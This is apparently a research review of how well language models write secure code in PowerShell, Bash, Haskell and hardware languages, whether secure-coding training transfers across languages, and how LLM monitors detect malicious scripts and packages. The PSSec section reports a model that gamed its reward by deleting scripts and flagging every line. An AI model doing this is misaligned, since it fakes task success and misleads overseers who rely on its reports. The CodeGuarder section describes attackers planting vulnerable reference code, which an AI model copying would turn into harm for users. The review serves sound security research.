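Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also leaves out serious flaws that appear only at run time, including ways to gain extra privileges, because PSScriptAnalyzer doesn't run the scripts or trace data through them. A script can fail because of a poorly chosen name, or pass even though it runs a command that an attacker supplied. GPT-4o's 34% is the share of its scripts that pass PSScriptAnalyzer, and the share that an attacker couldn't exploit may be much higher or lower.

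GPT-4o and o3-mini are also old models. OpenAI's models improved a great deal on CWEval between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models would probably do better in PowerShell too, though how much better is unknown.

#### Training small models in PowerShell

Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach small models to do the auditing and repair, using a training method called PSSec. They wanted a large model to write each script and a small, cheap one to check and correct it. The training took place entirely in PowerShell:

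1. They took another 100,000 scripts from The Stack and removed any that were also in the benchmark.
2. PSScriptAnalyzer reported the problems in each script, and GPT-4o used the report to write a repaired version. Scripts without problems stayed as they were, to teach the models to leave good code alone.
3. Small Qwen3 models learned from about 40,000 of these examples to produce both the report and the repaired script from the original script alone.
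4. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, then practised on about 2,400 scripts with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It earned up to 20 points for an accurate report and up to 10 for a clean repair.

The last step required several revisions because the model kept earning points without doing the task. It deleted whole scripts, which removed the warnings, or reported a problem on every line from 1 to 1,300, which made some of the reports correct. The researchers then penalized false reports and compared each repair with a reference version. Reinforcement learning failed completely when they skipped the third step, because the untrained model almost never produced an answer worth rewarding.

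The test used 2,000 separate scripts, some of which had no problems. The figures are percentages, except for F1, which is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Secure or insecure | F1 for naming rules | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 15.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o with rule documentation | 67.8 | 38.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o with PSScriptAnalyzer's report | – | – | 93.5 |
| PSSec, 8 billion parameters | 93.2 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
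| PSSec, 1.7 billion parameters | 93.4 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| PSSec, 1.7 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning | 91.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |

GPT-4o's results on this mixed set are much less impressive than the 87.2% in the audit. About 53% of the scripts that Zhang and colleagues collected for training had problems. If the test had the same mix, a model that called every script insecure would be right 53% of the time, and a model that returned every script unchanged would score 47% on repair. Unaided GPT-4o was only eight or nine points better than these trivial strategies.

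The trained models did far better, and training them showed that labels from an analyzer can replace scarce human ones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned most of PSScriptAnalyzer's rules from automatically generated examples. Running it on the test cost an estimated $0.50, against $50.80 for GPT-4o. But PSScriptAnalyzer supplied both the training labels and the test answers, so the model learned to imitate it. PSScriptAnalyzer itself is much faster, and GPT-4o, when given PSScriptAnalyzer's report, repaired more scripts than any of the trained models, for $14.70. A team that already has a good analyzer gains mainly lower costs from PSSec.

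Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models only on existing scripts, so it is unknown whether the training makes a model write secure scripts. They also trained and tested in the same language, so the results don't show how training in Python, for example, would affect results in PowerShell. GPT-4o's repairs of insecure scripts seem mostly sound. Of 50 checked by hand, 48 still worked and two were empty.

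### Bash and Haskell

For Bash, the nearest equivalent to PSSec is *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measures reliability. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three stages: first on a large amount of Bash code and general text, then on 12,334 examples with written reasoning, and finally through reinforcement learning scored partly by ShellCheck. They tested it on 952 automation tasks, of which 773 need a single command and 179 a longer script.

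The trained model's longer scripts worked in 94% of cases and passed all the checks, including ShellCheck, in 73%. The published improvement implies that the best competing model, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, scored about 61%. On single commands, the trained model scored 90%, against about 65% for DeepSeek. As with PSSec, the same analyzer helped to train and grade the model, which probably favours it over its competitors.

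Most of the faults that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove are failures to anticipate problems. In their main example, an untrained model writes a script that updates an application but doesn't check whether the download succeeded before restarting the service. This could break a company's server, but it wouldn't necessarily let an attacker in. None of the 952 tasks feeds a script malicious input, so the results don't show how often models write Bash that an attacker could exploit.

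There is even less evidence for Haskell, where research covers only whether generated programs work. The language should rule out some common flaws, since ordinary Haskell code can't read or write outside its allotted memory the way C can. But Haskell doesn't prevent a program from opening a file that an attacker chose or building an unsafe database query. For those flaws, CWEval's results suggest that much depends on whether popular Haskell libraries make the safe option easier to use than the unsafe one.

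Researchers could fill this gap for Bash and Haskell without a better analyzer, because CWEval evaluates programs by running them. They could rewrite its tasks, reference solutions and tests for both languages. A few dozen tasks would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Go and Python in checking login tokens.

### Hardware languages

A flaw in a circuit described in Verilog or VHDL is usually permanent once the chip is made, because a software update cannot rewire it. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SecRTL-Gen to measure how securely models write these hardware descriptions. The benchmark has 392 tasks, made from 98 designs in four open-source chip projects, with each design in Verilog, SystemVerilog, VHDL and Python. The Python versions use Amaranth, a library for describing hardware.

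In each task, the model is told what the design should do but not how to protect it. A specification might describe a circuit that encrypts data with a secret key, but omit the requirement that the circuit erase the key before another program can use it. The functional test checks the encrypted output, and the security test checks whether the leftover key can be read. The other tasks involve similar access-control failures, such as letting unauthorized software change a protected setting.

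Omitting security requirements from a prompt is realistic. In OpenTitan, one of the four projects, Yang and colleagues found 283 protective measures in separate configuration files and none that appeared only in the description of what a circuit does. An engineer knows to consult both, but someone who pastes only the functional description into a chatbot leaves out the protections.

Yang and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro) with their built-in reasoning mode off. Depending on the model, 73–79% of the designs worked and 15–35% passed the security test. MiniMax-M3 wrote working designs most often (79%), but only 20% of its designs passed the security test.

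The researchers then tried two changes to the prompt. The first required the model to write a security analysis before the design. The second also named the relevant CWE type and gave its official description. The table shows averages, in percent, over the five models and four languages.

| Prompt | Worked | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 76.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| With a security analysis first | 63.4 | 54.2 | 45.6 |
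| With the relevant CWE entry | 60.1 | 59.4 | 50.2 |

The CWE entry more than doubled the share of secure designs but reduced the share that worked by 16 percentage points. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in ordinary software, where CWE records made four open models' programs more secure on average but less often correct. In one task, the added security check was so strict that four out of five programs rejected a valid list of a user's preferred languages.

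#### Differences between the hardware languages

Averaging the published results over the five models gives the following percentages for each language.

| Language | Worked, specification only | Worked and secure, specification only | Worked, with CWE entry | Worked and secure, with CWE entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog | 83.7 | 23.5 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| SystemVerilog | 82.9 | 22.7 | 67.1 | 56.2 |
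| VHDL | 64.1 | 14.4 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| Python (Amaranth) | 74.5 | 15.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |

VHDL has the lowest score in every column, mainly because fewer of its designs worked. The working designs were secure at similar rates in all four languages. Without the CWE entry, 21–28% of them were secure in each language, and with it, 87% were secure in VHDL and 82–84% in the other three. One weakness of this calculation is that the designs that still worked after the prompt changed may have been easier to secure.

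Results for Python were no better than for Verilog, even though Python is the most familiar language to most models. Amaranth is a specialized Python library with its own way of expressing circuits, so general experience with Python may help only a little. A library can thus be low-resource even when its language is common.

The benchmark covers five types of weakness, and Yang and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other kinds of attack, such as those that measure a chip's power use. It also contains no software tasks with the same omissions, so it can't show whether models write insecure code more often in hardware languages than in C.

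### Language skill or security awareness

A model may write insecure code in a low-resource language because it does not know the language well enough to add the necessary protection, or because it writes working code without considering that protection is needed. More training in the language should help with the first problem, and security instructions should help with the second.

Most of the evidence suggests that capable models write insecure code because they lack awareness of the weaknesses. In the hardware tasks, the models could usually write the protection when told which weakness to avoid. In PowerShell, GPT-4o's repair rate rose from 30% to 80% when it received a list of the problems. The extra information did not teach the models the language in either case.

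The models also seem to have learned a good deal about hardware security that they don't apply when a request doesn't mention security. Asking for a security analysis, without giving any information about the weakness, raised the share of secure hardware designs by 31 percentage points. Naming the weakness added only another five points.

The problem also occurs in common languages. On CWEval, code from nearly all models in all five common languages let an attacker forge entries in the program's log. Preventing this means removing line breaks from the input, which any model that can write the rest of the program can do.

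Language skill still matters in some cases. In the PowerShell audit, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an F1 of only 2.1 out of 100 for naming broken rules, even when given the documentation. VHDL designs failed more often than Verilog designs, both with and without the CWE entry. Yang and colleagues built RTL-Obliger, a system that works out the missing security requirements and has the model revise its first draft to meet them. It raised the share of designs that both worked and were secure to 61.6%, though it had the advantage of a knowledge base covering the same five types of weakness as the test. In 73% of the system's failures, the model received security requirements but its revised design still didn't work or wasn't secure.

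Coding tools helped make up for GPT-5.4's lack of skill in Brainfuck, but they may be less able to make up for a lack of security awareness. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro such tools through MAGE, a system in which several AI agents write a hardware design, test it in simulation and correct it. Only 14.0% of the designs were secure, about the same as without the system (14.5%), because the agents tested only whether the designs worked. Adding an agent that wrote security tests raised the figure to 30.6%, still well below the 57% that the same model reached by writing a security analysis first. Each agent result comes from a single run.

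The evidence from PowerShell is weaker than that from hardware languages, because "awareness" there partly means knowing which habits PSScriptAnalyzer flags. For Bash and Haskell, nobody has separated the two causes. Researchers could do so by giving a model the same tasks in Python and Bash, with and without the relevant CWE entry, and counting how many programs work, how many are secure and how many are both. If the entry closed most of the gap in Bash, as it did in Verilog, adding a security instruction would be an easier remedy than collecting more shell scripts for training.

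## Whether secure-coding training carries over to languages it left out

If models write insecure code mainly because they don't consider security, training them to consider it in one language should help in others. In common languages, it often does. After training on Python problems alone, four models wrote more C, C++, JavaScript and Go programs that both worked and withstood an attack. But some studies count only security flaws and don't check whether the programs still work. In a study that checked both, an AI agent wrote fewer secure, working JavaScript programs after learning security lessons in Python. None of these studies tested PowerShell, Bash or Haskell.

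### Two measures of secure code

CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, has separate tests for functionality and security. The security tests check what a program does under attack, such as how long it runs, which memory it touches and what data it changes. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote at least two reference solutions for each task. One passes both sets of tests, and another works but fails the security tests. Together they show that the security flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking the program.

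The tasks cover 31 CWE types. They avoid outside libraries where possible, which let Peng and colleagues translate many of them between languages with a model and then correct the translations by hand. Eleven tasks on memory errors exist only in C.

The secure-and-correct rate counts the programs that pass both sets of tests as a share of all programs, whereas the secure share counts them as a share of working programs only. They are related by a simple formula:

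secure-and-correct rate = share of programs that work × secure share

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes 100 programs before security training and 100 for the same tasks afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 48 | 40 |
| Working but insecure | 32 | 10 |
| Not working | 20 | 50 |
| Secure share | 48/80 = 60% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 48/100 = 48% | 40/100 = 40% |

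The training could have produced these numbers without fixing any programs. If 22 insecure programs and eight secure ones stopped working, the secure share would still rise by 20 percentage points. The secure share helps someone decide whether to trust a program that works, but the secure-and-correct rate shows how often the model gives users what they need.

SafeCoder, an earlier method of secure-coding training, had similar results. Its developers tested function and security on separate tasks and found much more secure code with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues then tested the small model CodeLlama-7B on CWEval with and without SafeCoder training. With the training, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The secure share of working programs therefore rose slightly, from 45% to 48%. Peng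 and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations.

Comparing models by their secure share can also mislead when they solve different tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) therefore includes a comparison on the 271 of its 450 tasks that all six tested models solved. Even a newer model, Claude Fable 5, often failed to write secure code. It wrote working code for 91.1% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 25.1% of its programs were both working and secure.

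### Training on Python with SecPI

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. SecPI, published in April 2026, tries to make such models consider security unprompted, in three steps:

1. **Selecting problems.** Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode, a collection of 487,000 programming problems. A small OpenAI model listed the CWE types that a solution to each problem might contain. They kept the 1,327 problems with at least one, all with solutions in Python. Common risks included uncontrolled recursion and access to files outside the intended folder.
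2. **Writing out the reasoning.** A larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, solved each problem once. Its instructions were to identify CWE types that might apply, draft the code, then check the draft against them and revise it.
3. **Training the student.** A smaller model learned to produce the teacher's reasoning and code from the problem alone. The training examples left out the teacher's security instructions, so the student learned to do the analysis without being asked.

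Training a model with 32 billion parameters cost less than $100. The table shows the gains on CWEval in percentage points. The results for other languages combine C, C++, JavaScript and Go, and those for all tasks also include Python.

| Model | Secure-and-correct rate, other languages | Secure share, other languages | Secure-and-correct rate, all tasks | Secure share, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
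| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +31.0 | +14.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen 32B | +5.3 | +19.2 | +7.2 | +21.8 |
| Qwen 14B | +6.1 | +23.7 | +7.5 | +21.7 |
| Llama 70B | +4.5 | +18.5 | +8.4 | +18.9 |

QwQ gained as much in the other languages as it did overall, so the lack of training examples in them doesn't seem to have hurt it. Llama's secure-and-correct rate rose about half as much in the other languages as it did overall, so its gain in Python must have been larger than its overall gain. The table pools four languages, so the training could have failed to help in one of them without the table showing it.

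The trained models also wrote working programs less often. Over all tasks, the published figures imply that the share of working programs fell from 84% to 71% for QwQ and by 5 to 11 percentage points for the other three. Out of every 100 programs QwQ wrote before training, about 48 were working and secure, 36 were working but insecure, and 16 didn't work. After training, about 62 were working and secure, 9 were working but insecure, and 29 didn't work. Some insecure programs may have stopped working, but that can't explain the 14 additional working, secure programs.

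#### A habit more than new knowledge

The training seems mainly to have taught the models to look for flaws, which would help explain why it carried over to other languages. The share of QwQ's written reasoning on CWEval that contained a security-related word rose from about 46% before training to 100% afterwards. On average, the reasoning included keywords for 52% of the relevant CWE types after training, up from 15%.

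When Wang and colleagues also gave the untrained QwQ the teacher's security instructions, its secure-and-correct rate rose from 48.2% to 60.7%, almost as high as the trained model's 62.2%. QwQ evidently already had much of the knowledge it needed. Telling the teacher in advance which CWE types applied made the training less effective, because the teacher then skipped the search for possible flaws.

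The choice of training problems also mattered. When the researchers trained QwQ on KodCode problems unrelated to security, with the same instructions to the teacher, its secure-and-correct rate still rose by 7.6 points. Training on programming-contest problems raised the secure share by 7.5 points but lowered the secure-and-correct rate by 2.3 points, as in the invented example.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on problems involving injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as instructions, and then tested it on memory errors. They also tried the reverse. They report large gains in both directions, which would be encouraging for languages with unusual flaws. But their table gives a secure-and-correct rate of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3%. The first can't exceed the second, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

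### Training on C and C++ with Tree-like Self-Play

Ordinary fine-tuning on secure programs teaches a model to reproduce every part of them, although only a few parts affect security. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, concentrate the training on those parts. Their method, Tree-like Self-Play, appeared in June 2026 and works as follows:

1. The researchers took 1,353 repaired functions from a dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities. A language model marked the places where a programmer might make an insecure choice, such as just before the code copies text into a fixed amount of memory.
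2. The model in training received each function up to a marked place and wrote its own continuation.
3. Training made the original, secure continuation more likely compared with the model's own. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model.

For each marked place, training minimizes this loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(*f*(secure version) − *f*(own version))))

Here *f* is λ × log(new probability / old probability), which measures how much more likely the model is to write a version now than at the start of the round. The constant λ controls how strongly this change affects the loss. The loss falls as *f* for the secure version rises relative to *f* for the model's own version. The published algorithm uses every pair without checking that the model's own version is insecure, so some training examples may penalize secure code.

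Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on C and C++ and tested them on Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. The table gives the total number of vulnerabilities found across all four languages.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-play without marked places | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 |
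| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 |

Tree-like Self-Play reduced the count by 18% for CodeLlama, 46% for the larger Qwen model and 56% for the smaller one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same C and C++ code increased it for both Qwen models. Training on secure code in one language therefore doesn't automatically make code in other languages more secure.

These counts are weaker evidence than SecPI's results. In the C and C++ test, a language model counted the vulnerabilities, whereas CWEval runs an attack. A total also depends on how much code a model writes, since an unfinished program has fewer places for a flaw. The results aren't split by language, so a large improvement in Python could hide a failure in Ruby. The three CodeLlama counts (115, 103 and 94) also match those Chen, Zhang and colleagues report for their C and C++ test, so one set may be a copying error.

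The researchers checked general programming ability with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The share solved rose from 34.5% to 35.2% for CodeLlama and from 51.6% to 58.9% for the larger Qwen model. But HumanEval covers only Python and uses different problems from the security test. SafeCoder also appeared harmless when its developers tested function and security separately.

### Adding security knowledge without retraining

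A developer can also include security advice in each request, which works even for closed models. Adding advice for a new language is easier than retraining the model, provided someone has written the advice.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) builds a library of advice from 704 real vulnerabilities and their fixes. A model summarizes each CWE type as a short guideline, and a program cuts each example down to the lines that affect security. For each request, the model writes a draft and explains what could go wrong. RESCUE uses the draft and the explanation to find relevant guidelines and examples, and the model then writes the final program.

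Shi and Zhang tested six models on 94 security tasks. RESCUE's secure-and-correct rate was on average 4.8 points above that of the next-best method. This comparison between methods doesn't show how well advice from one language works in another. The choice of measure also matters, because a rival method, INDICT, produced more programs that passed the security checks than RESCUE did but had the lowest share of working programs of any method.

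#### CodeGuarder with and without the target language

In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a library of security advice doesn't cover the target language. The library in their system, CodeGuarder, contains an explanation and a repair for each of about 15,000 security problems in C, C++, Java and Python. CodeGuarder splits a request into smaller jobs, looks up advice for each, and keeps the advice for the five jobs most likely to lead to a flaw.

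CodeGuarder works alongside a system that gives the model existing code to imitate. Lin and colleagues tested it with clean reference code and in two settings where an attacker had planted vulnerable examples. The attacker knew the users' requests in only one of these two settings. The table shows the average relative increase in the share of programs that passed a security check.

| Reference code | With advice on the target language | Without it |
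|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| Planted flaws, requests known | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| Planted flaws, requests unknown | 21.9% | 13.5% |

CodeGuarder thus kept about 60–80% of its benefit without advice on the target language. Even with that advice, the share of programs that passed rose only about 12 percentage points, from 60.8% to 73.1%, when the reference code was clean. Some of the languages are also closely related, so when advice on C++ is missing, for example, advice on C may cover many of the same mistakes.

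The security check was a static detector, and the tasks had no functional tests. Lin and colleagues instead measured how closely each program resembled a reference program, and found that the resemblance increased slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but a program that resembles the reference can still have a bug that stops it from working. Lin and colleagues separately tested whether programs worked, using ordinary Python problems.

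*SEEK* (2026), a newer method that also looks up security advice, provides weak evidence that a small amount of advice can be enough. Python accounts for only 13% of the fixes in its library, yet 79% of its Python programs passed the same kind of check, compared with 71% of its C programs. But CodeGuarder did better in Python, at 84%, and Python programs may pass more often for other reasons.

### Python lessons in other languages with PRECEPT

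AI coding agents often repeat a security mistake after correcting it. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three agents the security tests their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, almost as often as agents that had never seen it (27.5%).

PRECEPT, published in November 2026, keeps the lessons in a written library that the agent consults before coding. The library starts with published security principles, many of them from OWASP. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, and other copies of the same model examine its failures and propose changes to the library. For example, a vague instruction to validate data might become a rule to limit the number and size of entries in a shared store. PRECEPT tests each change with new attempts and keeps it only if it helps. It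 rejects a change if the share of working code falls clearly more than three points below that of the agent without a library.

Guo and colleagues trained on 507 Python tasks, with all three agents running on the open model Qwen3.6. On new Python tasks, the share of secure code rose from 80–82% to 97–98.5%. The share of working code didn't fall, so the share that was both secure and correct rose by 9 to 12 points.

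They then gave one agent, Qwen Code, its Python library to use on 46 CWEval tasks in five languages. For comparison, they also gave it a library of published principles that included advice for each language but no lessons from the agent's own failures. The table gives percentages for the three languages where the comparison is clearest. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Language | Library | Worked | Secure share | Secure-and-correct rate |
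|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | None | 84.0 | 70.2 | 59 |
| Python | Learned in Python | 87.9 | 88.6 | 78 |
| Python | Published principles | 79.0 | 89.9 | 71 |
| Go | None | 81.4 | 64.9 | 53 |
| Go | Learned in Python | 95.0 | 91.2 | 87 |
| Go | Published principles | 81.4 | 93.0 | 76 |
| JavaScript | None | 86.7 | 60.3 | 52 |
| JavaScript | Learned in Python | 60.0 | 77.8 | 47 |
| JavaScript | Published principles | 74.4 | 85.1 | 63 |

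In JavaScript, the Python library raised the share of working programs that were secure by 17.5 points, but lowered the share of all programs that were both working and secure by about 5.5 points. The agent attempted each of nine tasks ten times. Without a library, 47 of its 90 programs were working and secure, and 31 were working but insecure. With the library, the counts were 42 and 12. These changes are uncertain because there were only nine tasks, and the rise in the secure share of working programs was not statistically significant.

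The Go result looks much better, but it may be partly an error. Seven tasks with ten attempts each should give 70 programs, but the published percentages with the library fit 57 working programs out of 60, as does the average over all five languages. One task therefore seems to be missing. Without a library, the agent also wrote 57 working Go programs, but out of 70. If the agent with the library failed every attempt at the missing task, the library had no effect on how many Go programs worked. The secure share of working programs would still have risen, from 37 of 57 to 52 of 57.

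The Python library also lowered the share of C and C++ programs that worked. With the library, 70% worked in each language, compared with about 80% in C++ without it. About 51% of C programs and 60% of C++ programs were both secure and correct with the library, compared with 68% and 72% with the published principles. In C, C++ and JavaScript, advice written for the target language did better than lessons learned in Python.

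Applying a principle too widely can make the agent's code less likely to work, and this happened even in Python. One principle was to fill in templates with a particular Python function. The agent also used the function on web templates written in a different notation, which left stray braces in the output. On the command-injection tasks, programs failed their functional tests in 72% of the attempts in which the agent had read this principle and in 33% of the others.

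The lessons transferred more easily between models than between languages. A library of lessons learned with Qwen3.6 raised the share of secure code from another model, Mistral Medium 3.5, from 82% to 97% on Python tasks, while the share of code that worked fell by two points. But the Python lessons didn't help with adding features to existing Python projects, where about 13% of working code was secure with or without them. Many of those tasks required knowing how each project enforced its security rules.

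### Why the studies seem to disagree

SecPI appears to transfer well, CodeGuarder somewhat less well, and PRECEPT only in part. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Source of the lessons | Languages tested | What it measured | Did it test whether the same programs worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (SecPI) | Python | C, C++, JavaScript, Go | Secure share and secure-and-correct rate | Yes |
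| Chen, Zhang and colleagues (Tree-like Self-Play) | C, C++ | Python, JavaScript, Go, Ruby | Number of vulnerabilities | No |
| Lin and colleagues (CodeGuarder) | Languages other than the target | C, C++, Java, Python | Share of all programs that passed a static detector | No |
| Guo and colleagues (PRECEPT) | Python | C, C++, JavaScript, Go | Share that worked and secure share | Yes |

The two studies that also tested whether the programs worked agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, security lessons learned in Python raised the secure share in other languages but lowered the working share. The secure-and-correct rate rises only if the secure share grows by a larger factor than the working share shrinks. After SecPI training, QwQ's secure share over all CWEval tasks was 1.52 times its previous level and its working share was 0.85 times its previous level, so the secure-and-correct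 rate rose by 29%. For PRECEPT in JavaScript, the corresponding figures were 1.29 and 0.69, so the rate fell by 11%.

Tree-like Self-Play and CodeGuarder may have made programs more secure while keeping them working, or some of the improvement may have come from programs that no longer worked. Running functional tests on the same programs would show which happened.

### What PowerShell and Haskell would require

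All the target languages in these studies are widely used, and models have seen far more code in them than in PowerShell or Haskell. Extending the results to those two languages requires several assumptions.

For the training to carry over, the model would already need to know the new language's safe alternatives. SecPI mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it has, so it can't supply a PowerShell command for protecting passwords if the model has never learned one. The leading models probably know the common safe alternatives. The hardware-language study is encouraging because asking for a security analysis also made VHDL designs more secure.

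The model would also have to add the protection without breaking the program, which may be the bigger problem in Haskell. If security lessons reduced working code by the same proportion as PRECEPT's did in JavaScript, GPT-5's 42% success rate on Lang and colleagues' Haskell problems would fall to 29%.

Finally, the flaws would have to resemble those in the training language. Many CWEval tasks are translations of one another, so a model trained on Python often encounters a familiar flaw in a new syntax. Some flaws would be familiar in PowerShell and Haskell too, such as opening a file that an attacker chose. Others depend on the language, such as those caused by the way PowerShell turns text into commands. SecPI's test on new types of flaws suggests that the habit of looking for problems may help with these, but its results are too unreliable to show how much.

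A direct test would be to train a model on SecPI's Python problems and run functional and security tests on the PowerShell scripts it writes. The test should also include a model without this training that is given published PowerShell security advice, because advice for the target language beat lessons from Python in most of PRECEPT's comparisons.

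## Detecting malicious scripts and packages across languages

A malicious-code monitor has to judge intent, which is hard to infer from a single command because administrators and attackers both delete files, change security settings and connect to remote machines. A monitor's accuracy can also depend on the language, and the clearest evidence is a November 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike. A general-purpose model classified about 90% of scripts correctly in Bash, JavaScript, PowerShell and Python, but only 53% in Batch, where labeling every script harmless would have scored 72%. Monitors for software packages have moved from Python to JavaScript with little loss in performance, although much of that is due to the general-purpose models inside them.

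### CrowdStrike's test in five languages

Apostu, Preda and colleagues (*AutoMalDesc*, 2025) wanted a model that could read a script without running it, classify it as malicious or benign, and describe what it does. They took their scripts from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. The test set has 3,636 scripts, and a separate "seed" set has 900.

The labels for both sets came from pattern-matching rules that picked out known malware, a sandbox (an isolated computer) that ran the scripts and recorded their actions, and security experts who read each script alongside the sandbox's report. This is more careful than most malware labelling, but the benign scripts may still be unusual because people tend to upload files they already find suspicious.

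The training used few verified examples and many that the model labelled itself:

1. Apostu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the 900 seed scripts.
2. The fine-tuned model judged and described another 157,126 scripts, three times each, with different amounts of randomness.
3. A filter removed unusable answers, scripts whose verdict changed between attempts, and verdicts in which the model had less than 90% confidence. A second model removed 219 descriptions that contradicted their verdicts. This left 101,277 scripts.
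4. A second round of fine-tuning used the seed scripts and the 101,277 self-labelled ones.

The filter selects consistent, confident answers, which are not necessarily correct. If a model is confidently wrong about some type of script, training it on its own answers could reinforce the error.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The fourth column is the score for always giving the more common answer in that language.

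| Language | Benign scripts | Malicious scripts | Same answer every time | Before training | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 295 | 512 | 63.4 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| Batch | 594 | 226 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| JavaScript | 380 | 475 | 55.6 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| PowerShell | 311 | 345 | 52.6 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Python | 236 | 262 | 52.6 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 92.6 |

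Training helped most in Batch, but the final model is still weakest there. It makes 144 errors in Batch, about a third fewer than the 226 made by a rule that always answers "benign". In Bash and PowerShell, it makes about 90% fewer errors than the equivalent rule.

Across all five languages, the second round corrected 110 false alarms and 49 missed malicious scripts. Judging by the accuracy figures, it also introduced about 80 new errors. Human reviewers found that the second model's descriptions sometimes exaggerated the danger of benign scripts and that 14 of them contained invented details. Eight of those 14 described Batch scripts, compared with three after the first round.

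### Why Batch did so badly

The untrained model judged 432 Batch scripts correctly and 388 incorrectly. Only 226 of the scripts were malicious, so at least 162 of the errors were benign scripts flagged as malicious. The false-positive rate was therefore between 27% and 65%.

The model was worse at judging Batch scripts than scripts in the other four languages. Batch is the only language in the test with more benign scripts than malicious ones, so false alarms reduce accuracy more there, but that can't fully explain the model's lower score. Its accuracy in the other four languages was too high for it to have flagged more than 22% of benign scripts or missed more than 20% of malicious ones. Even with both error rates at those limits, it would have scored about 79% in Batch, above its actual score.

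A shortage of public code is a poor explanation for the low accuracy on Batch. *StarCoder*'s table lists similar numbers of Batch and PowerShell files, yet accuracy before training was highest for PowerShell and lowest for Batch. Llama's training data may have a different balance, but the model could clearly recognize Batch. It named the language correctly for 92.3% of the Batch scripts, a higher rate than for Bash or PowerShell, although naming a language is much easier than following a program written in it.

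A shortage of malicious examples is a more plausible explanation. Apostu and colleagues list nine earlier datasets of malicious scripts and packages. None includes Batch, while two contain more than 4,000 malicious PowerShell scripts each. Researchers have probably also written less about Batch malware, which would leave a model with less to learn from.

However, the training results suggest that the model didn't need many examples. Its accuracy in Batch rose by 25 percentage points after the first round, which included only 167 Batch scripts, and by another 4.5 points after the second, which added 5,350. A model can learn the threshold between suspicious and normal from 167 scripts, though it can't learn a programming language from so few. It also can't have improved simply by copying the share of malicious Batch scripts in the seed set, which was 62%, compared with 28% in the test.

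The untrained model may therefore have understood many of the scripts but had a poor idea of what ordinary Batch looks like. Batch files mostly do administrative work, such as changing settings and starting other programs, and a model could easily mistake that for an attack. A model's prompt can also affect what it calls malicious. In an early version of the instructions for writing the seed descriptions, Apostu and colleagues told Llama to act as a senior malware analyst, and it described about a quarter of the clean scripts as malicious. Mistaking administrative work for attacks does not fully explain the result, because PowerShell is also an administrator's language and the model did very well in it. Errors in the Batch labels could also account for some of the difference.

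The published accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed malicious scripts. The final model's 144 mistakes in Batch could all be false alarms, or it could be missing up to 64% of the malicious scripts. A company would need to know how many of each there are before using the model.

Because the training covered all five languages, the improvement in Batch isn't evidence of transfer. Repeating the experiment without the Batch scripts would show how much training on the other four languages improves a monitor's performance on Batch. Apostu and colleagues have published the labels and file identifiers, so anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal could run this test. Newer models would be worth including, since Llama 3.3 dates from 2024.

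### Patterns from Python packages applied to JavaScript

A package is a bundle of code that developers download and build into their programs. The main public collections are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and attackers publish malicious packages in both, often under names similar to those of popular packages. Simple monitors check for risky operations and raise many false alarms. Among 18,137 Python packages, PyPI's malware checks flagged nearly all the malicious ones but also about 8,400 of the 9,600 benign ones.

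Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, built a monitor called PyGuard from these mistakes. They ran four existing tools on the 18,137 packages and collected both the malicious code and the harmless code that the tools had wrongly flagged. PyGuard then replaces code with a list of actions:

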